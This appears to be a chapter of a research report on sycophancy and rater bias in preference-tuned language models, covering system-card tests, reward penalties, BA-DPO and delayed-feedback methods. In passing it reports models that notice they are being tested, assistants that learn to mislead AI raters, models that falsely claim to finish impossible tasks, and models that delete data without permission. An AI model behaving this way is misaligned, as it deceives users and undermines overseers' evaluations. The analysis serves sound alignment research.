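In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. When rates differ this much by topic, a change in the mix of topics can lower the overall rate even as the model gets worse. Suppose relationships make up 10% of conversations, with a rate of 8%, and the rate elsewhere is 1%. The overall rate is 1.7%. If the relationship rate then rises to 12% but the share of such conversations falls to 4%, the overall rate drops to 1.4%.

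Testers can use the training data to decide which groups to examine first. Suppose that users in the 2% group give a thumbs-up to 80% of harmful responses and 20% of sound ones, while everyone else does the reverse. If both kinds of response are equally common in each group, harmful responses receive 21% approval overall and sound ones 79%. The problem is invisible in these overall figures, but harmful responses earn more reward within the small group, and tuning will make the model favour them there if it can recognise the group. The developer should therefore compute approval separately for each kind of conversation, find those where questionable responses earned the highest rewards, and build test prompts from them.

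### Recent system cards

Developers publish many of their release tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also measures the opposite fault, "wet blanket" responses that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These became slightly more common. Reporting both measures makes it easier to spot a model that scores better on sycophancy only because it has become too critical.

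Anthropic reports mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on its standard safety tests, which include user wellbeing. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved some of the results. A developer should therefore test a model both with and without its product's instructions, since the product's users get the model with them, while businesses that build on the model may get something closer to the version without them.

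In May 2025 OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. By September 2026 the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* included tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so a bad reply in the middle of a conversation lowers it even if the last reply is sound. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three topics. Among the card's health and alignment results, these tests come closest to measuring sycophancy, but they could miss some forms of it, since a model can flatter a user's business plan without encouraging emotional reliance.

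OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users reported factual errors by earlier models, to see whether the new models make the same mistakes. GPT-6 Astra repeated them significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Using complaints this way is safer than rewarding the model for avoiding them, because a grader still has to check the facts. However, the test covers only errors that users noticed, and they are unlikely to notice a false claim that pleases them.

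Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a newer problem for nearly all these tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. When the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence either way. A model that flatters users could likewise answer frankly when a question is obviously a test.

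OpenAI tried to make testing more realistic by using 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of its coding agent. It removed the last step of each conversation and had the new model produce that step again with simulated tools. A judge asked to identify the original chose the new version 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

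OpenAI used the method to look for actions such as deleting data without permission, and found 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same method could test for sycophancy by replaying conversations in which users stated a false belief or asked for approval of a bad plan. It would not show how users react to the new reply, so a pattern that builds over many turns, as the user seeks reassurance and the model gives it, could still go unnoticed until after release.

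## Correcting the labels, the reward or the training

A developer who finds a rater bias can collect different labels, correct the reward fitted to them, or change how training uses them. Collecting better labels takes people's time. Correcting the reward or the training usually takes less work, but most of these corrections need a program that reliably recognises the unwanted feature, and they remove only the biases that the developer has specified.

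### Changing who judges

The obvious remedy for author-coupled labelling is to have strangers judge the responses. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people reward answers matching their own mistakes, strangers will choose corrections more often than users do, though this is untested. Strangers may still find agreement kinder, so the change would address only one of the two causes Shapira and colleagues propose. Strangers also have to be paid and have to guess what the user wanted. A cheaper compromise is to send them only the conversations in which a user made a checkable claim.

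Recruiting better raters reduces random error more than it reduces bias. Even the gain in reliability may be small, since *JudgmentBench* cites evidence that novices can match experienced raters when both compare responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that hiring more annotators into the same stressful job does not remove a bias that the job produces.

Raters with opposite leanings cancel each other out only if the leanings balance. *BA-DPO* simulated 60 annotators who judged signed responses. Most favoured names associated with Black Americans, while one group of 20 leaned the other way on average. That group's votes weakened the measured preference, but DPO still raised the probability of signing with a name associated with Black Americans from 52% to 99%.

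Weighting raters by reliability has a similar weakness, because a rater who shares the majority's bias looks reliable. The same paper adapted Crowd-PrefRL, which gives less weight to raters whose choices the policy predicts badly. In a single run on real raters' labels, the tuned model's answers averaged 386 tokens, compared with 385 under ordinary DPO.

Developers can also balance the comparisons so that long and short responses, or formatted and plain ones, win equally often. Singhal and colleagues found that balancing by length can remove most of what a reward model would otherwise learn. Balancing also discards comparisons in which the longer answer won because it was better.

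Adding examples designed to discourage a bias may not reduce it on topics the examples don't cover. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an attempt to train models on survey questions whose correct answers did not depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on questions of the same kind, but not on questions about politics or philosophy.

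### Asking later, and asking why

A rater who sees how the advice turned out is harder to fool. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products while the customer did not. In training, a language model played the customer, talked to the assistant and decided what to buy. The customer compared two versions of the service only after a simulator revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement. An assistant can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but it cannot change what the customer later learns about the product, such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

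The team then had 200 people use assistants trained with immediate or delayed ratings. Each person gave a rating from 1 to 5 before learning the outcome and another afterwards.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
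| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why an ordinary satisfaction survey would not detect the difference. The benefit score is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scores higher the closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one.

The experiment suited the method unusually well because a purchase has a clear outcome and the simulator had a table of the true features. Advice about a quarrel has no clear outcome and no such table, and a simulator that shared the user's false belief would confirm that belief. On a general test of sycophancy, delayed ratings lowered the score only slightly, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.667.

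Asking raters for their reasons could show whether they chose a response because it was right or because it was kind. There is little evidence on whether this improves training. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators gave a reason for each of their judgments of 48 conversations, but they still agreed only moderately on which were sycophantic (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). We can't tell whether giving reasons helped, because there was no comparison group that judged without them. People may also invent respectable reasons for a choice they made on impulse.

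### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues correct the reward rather than the labels. When the user is wrong in a prompt, they require the tuned policy to agree no more often than the base policy does. Among policies that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary tuned policy, to preserve as much of the tuning as possible.

The condition limits only the total probability of agreeing responses, so the closest policy keeps the tuned policy's proportions among the agreeing responses and among the corrections. It multiplies the probability of every agreeing response by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing response does this, with a factor of $e^{-\beta\lambda}$.

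Without a penalty, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the average weights of agreeing responses and corrections. With the penalty, the multiplier is $e^{-\beta\lambda}\,m_1/m_0$. Setting this to 1 and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero if tuning would not have increased agreement anyway.

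Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, reward depends only on agreement, and $\beta = 5$. Then $m_1/m_0 = 1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, and $\lambda = \ln(7.6)/5 \approx 0.41$, which equals the reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing. With this $\lambda$, a policy that agreed 30% of the time before tuning would still do so afterwards, instead of reaching 76%.

When rewards vary within each group, the penalty can differ greatly from the average gap. In the earlier example, where 1% of agreeing responses were charming enough to score 3, agreeing responses scored on average 0.97 lower than corrections. The formula gives no penalty at $\beta = 1$ but a penalty of 0.47 at $\beta = 3$, where the charming responses have begun to dominate.

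Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts containing a false claim. It keeps the average rate of agreement at its original level, though agreement may still rise on some prompts. Neither version makes the model less sycophantic than the base policy.

### The detector behind the penalty

The penalty needs a program that recognises agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong, or it would also apply to agreement with true claims. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to detect whether responses to personal dilemmas suggested that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of cases. The annotators agreed with one another in only 75.2%, so some of the difficulty comes from the question itself.

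Small gaps in a detector matter because training makes the responses it misses more common. Suppose the detector misses one in ten agreeing responses, perhaps those that agree by implication, and the penalty is 0.41 as before. The missed responses start at 3% of the total, and tuning still multiplies their odds against corrections by 7.6. Agreement rises from 30% to 42%, and the detector misses nearly half of it. But the detected rate falls from 27% to 23%, so the developer would think the penalty had worked.

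Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty is the smallest sufficient change but do not test it in training. Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty with best-of-N selection. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to score sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. They then measured how much more a model praised a poem when the user said they liked it. Selecting from up to 32 responses with the ordinary reward increased this difference, while selecting with the corrected reward reduced it. Papadatos and Freedman warn that such probes can be brittle. Training a policy on the corrected reward would be a harder test than selecting among existing responses, because the policy can learn new ways to avoid the probe.

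OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a related correction used in a product. The company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Much else changed between the models, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement. If the same kind of grader supplied both the training signal and the test scores, the results would also omit any sycophancy that the grader fails to detect.

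### When a correction moves the bias

Penalising one feature can strengthen another, as *Reward Bias Substitution* shows with a length penalty. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, subtracting up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
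| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model also became worse at expressing more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty is the likely cause. One explanation is that hedging makes answers longer, and reward models tend to give it lower scores anyway.

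Length penalties could also encourage sycophancy. Across eight models, responses that took the user's side in a quarrel were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

### Estimating the bias during training

*BA-DPO* proposes a change to the DPO loss that separates the raters' bias from the quality of the responses. The developer declares a feature, and each rater $k$ gets a bias parameter $\theta_k$. The loss is

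$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u + \theta_k\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big]$$

where $u$ is the difference between the rewards that DPO infers for the chosen and rejected responses, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are 1 if those responses have the feature and 0 if not. Training fits the policy and the biases together, then discards the biases. If the developer doesn't know who supplied each label, all raters can share one parameter.

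The bias parameter changes how much each comparison affects the policy. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time and $\theta$ has reached 0.41. At the start of training, $u$ is zero and ordinary DPO gives every comparison a weight of 0.5. BA-DPO gives a weight of 0.4 to comparisons where the rater chose agreement and 0.6 to those where the rater chose a correction. The two groups' effects on the policy's rate of agreement then cancel out (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6), so the rate stays the same.

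The labels alone cannot determine how much of a shared preference is bias, so the outcome depends on how training runs. Training starts from the base policy with all bias terms at zero and uses a much larger learning rate for the bias terms than for the policy. The bias terms therefore fit the shared preference before the policy does, and the policy's rate stays close to the base policy's.

The planted-bias experiment added signatures to pairs of responses from a public dataset. Its simulated annotators favoured names associated with women and with Black Americans. Between responses that were otherwise equal, they chose the woman's name about 72% of the time and the Black-associated name about 67% of the time. For real annotators, the study used about 31,000 judgments by the 227 annotators of MultiPref and declared length as the feature. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion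 parameters:

| Method | Women's names | Black-associated names | Average length, real annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 50% | 52% | 289 tokens |
| DPO | 96% | 99% | 385 |
| BA-DPO, one shared parameter | 55% | 61% | 341 |
| Group-DRO | 93% | 94% | 390 |
| EM-DPO with MinMax-DPO | 92% | 70% | not tested |
| R-DPO | 97% | about 97% or more | 311 |
| SamPO | 94% | 98% | 421 |

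BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift on the names across this model and one with 8 billion parameters, with no loss of quality as measured by a reward model. The test favored BA-DPO because the simulated annotators chose by the same formula that the method assumes.

Group-DRO gives extra weight to whichever group of raters the policy currently fits worst. EM-DPO sorts raters into types and trains a policy for each, and MinMax-DPO then mixes the policies. These methods address disagreement between raters, so they do little about a bias that nearly all raters share.

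R-DPO and SamPO correct only for length. R-DPO shortened answers more than BA-DPO did, but it predicted the annotators' choices less well on new pairs that differed clearly in length than on other pairs, which suggests that it had begun to favour short answers. At its published strength, R-DPO again replaced one bias with another, cutting answers to 138 tokens but raising the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO.

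BA-DPO has the same weakness when the developer overlooks a feature. When the researchers declared only the gender of the names, the method removed 28% of the gender bias and left the racial bias at 99%.

### Reducing the pressure

If nobody can identify the bias, the developer can still optimise less, but this also weakens the effect of raters' good judgments. Suppose that raters prefer correct answers 70% of the time and flattering ones 55% of the time, and that the two features occur independently and their rewards add up. A base policy is correct 50% of the time and flatters 30% of the time. At $\beta = 10$, it becomes correct almost always but flatters 76% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 2 reduces flattery to 39% but also reduces correctness to 84%.

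Giving user signals a small weight is more selective, because it limits their influence without weakening the other rewards. It does not remove the bias, though. Even at the lower weight in Meta's heart experiment, "bye" became nearly three times as common. Treating helpfulness as a constraint is stricter. In a weighted sum, enough extra hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness, but under a constraint, a response below a minimum helpfulness score would get no reward for hearts. Han and colleagues suggested such a rule but did not test it. It would still allow flattery in any response that the helpfulness model scored above the minimum.

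Early stopping, like the win-rate limit Meta adopted for its AI characters, works best when the harm appears late in training, for example when a few very high scores dominate only under strong optimisation. An ordinary reward gap increases the unwanted feature from the first update, so stopping early only reduces the damage.

Companies can also keep user signals out of the reward and use them to select data. Using them to choose which responses the model should imitate is a form of best-of-N selection and favours whatever users like. It is safer to use them to choose which requests need better answers, because a complaint then only identifies a possible failure and someone with reference material decides what was wrong. GPT-5 also gives user signals a limited role, in training the router that decides which model should answer. The router learns from users' preferences and from when they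 switch models, but also from measured correctness.

### Replacing human judgment

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for non-human feedback. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by written principles, and its judgments train the reward model. This costs far less than hiring annotators. Anyone can also read and dispute the principles, whereas a 55% lean among anonymous raters is easy to overlook.

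The AI judge is also biased, however. In the *BA-DPO* study, the reward model that judged quality gave higher scores to the methods that produced longer answers. Commercial models have also chosen the more sycophantic of two responses much more often than people did. Principles can cause problems too. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, instructions to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony slightly increased inappropriate agreement.

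An AI judge also needs to know more than the user does. The raters in Liang and colleagues' training runs were language models, and the assistant learned to mislead them when they judged only the conversation. Seeing the outcome protected them. Using an AI model to filter the data has similar limits. When Williams and colleagues did this, their booking assistant learned to discourage bookings instead of lying about them.

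Rewards that a program can check don't depend on the raters' taste. They suit mathematics and code, but developers can extend them by creating situations where they know the honest answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools, removed images and set impossible coding tasks, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. The reasoning version of GPT-5 deceived users in 11% of tests with broken tools, compared with 61% for the earlier o3, and in 17% of impossible coding tasks, compared with 47% for o3. The same approach would suit the failed restaurant booking. But a program can't determine how warm a reply should be, and it may reward an answer that passes its check for the wrong reason. Other habits can also grow during training on checkable tasks, as when OLMo 3 began to echo users' opinions more often.

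### Who decides what counts as a bias

Every correction above needs someone to decide which preferences are mistakes, and for length the answer is unclear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction but also questions whether human preferences should be independent of length, since thorough answers tend to be longer and some users ask for detail.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' lean towards agreement was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, so a general penalty on agreement would remove many good responses along with the bad. Evidence can settle whether to agree with a user's factual claim, but it usually can't settle which tone is right. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users found it too formal, adding phrases such as "Good question", and reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. But a developer complained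 in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that such praise was now appearing in responses where it had not been before.

*BA-DPO* makes the choice explicit by letting the developer set a target for how often the feature appears. For names in a signature, half is a reasonable target, and a further round of training brought the DPO model from 96% and 99% to about 50% and 47%. Length and warmth have no such target. The paper calls choosing one a normative decision and recommends involving the people it affects. Regret offers some guidance, because the developer has good reason to discount approval that people withdraw once they know the outcome, as many of Liang and colleagues' shoppers did.

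Personalisation gives each user what that user prefers, which seems to avoid the decision. It works well for matters of taste, such as short answers or vegan recipes, where averaging over everyone serves some people badly. But it can also reproduce each user's own bias. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found that models often become more sycophantic when they are given a user's earlier interactions as context.

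In the earlier example of salt in bread, one person in five chooses praise for the bad plan 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. Tuning one model for everyone at $\beta = 5$ lowers the rate of praise from 30% to 22%. Tuning separately for each group lowers it to 5% for the majority but raises it to 99.8% for the minority, who are the people most likely to follow the plan. The overall rate would be 24%, so the change would be hard to see in the average.

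A developer could let users choose the tone and format but not the facts. Requests that could affect both tone and facts are harder to handle. For example, a model can follow a user's standing request for encouragement by correcting a mistake kindly or by leaving the correction out.
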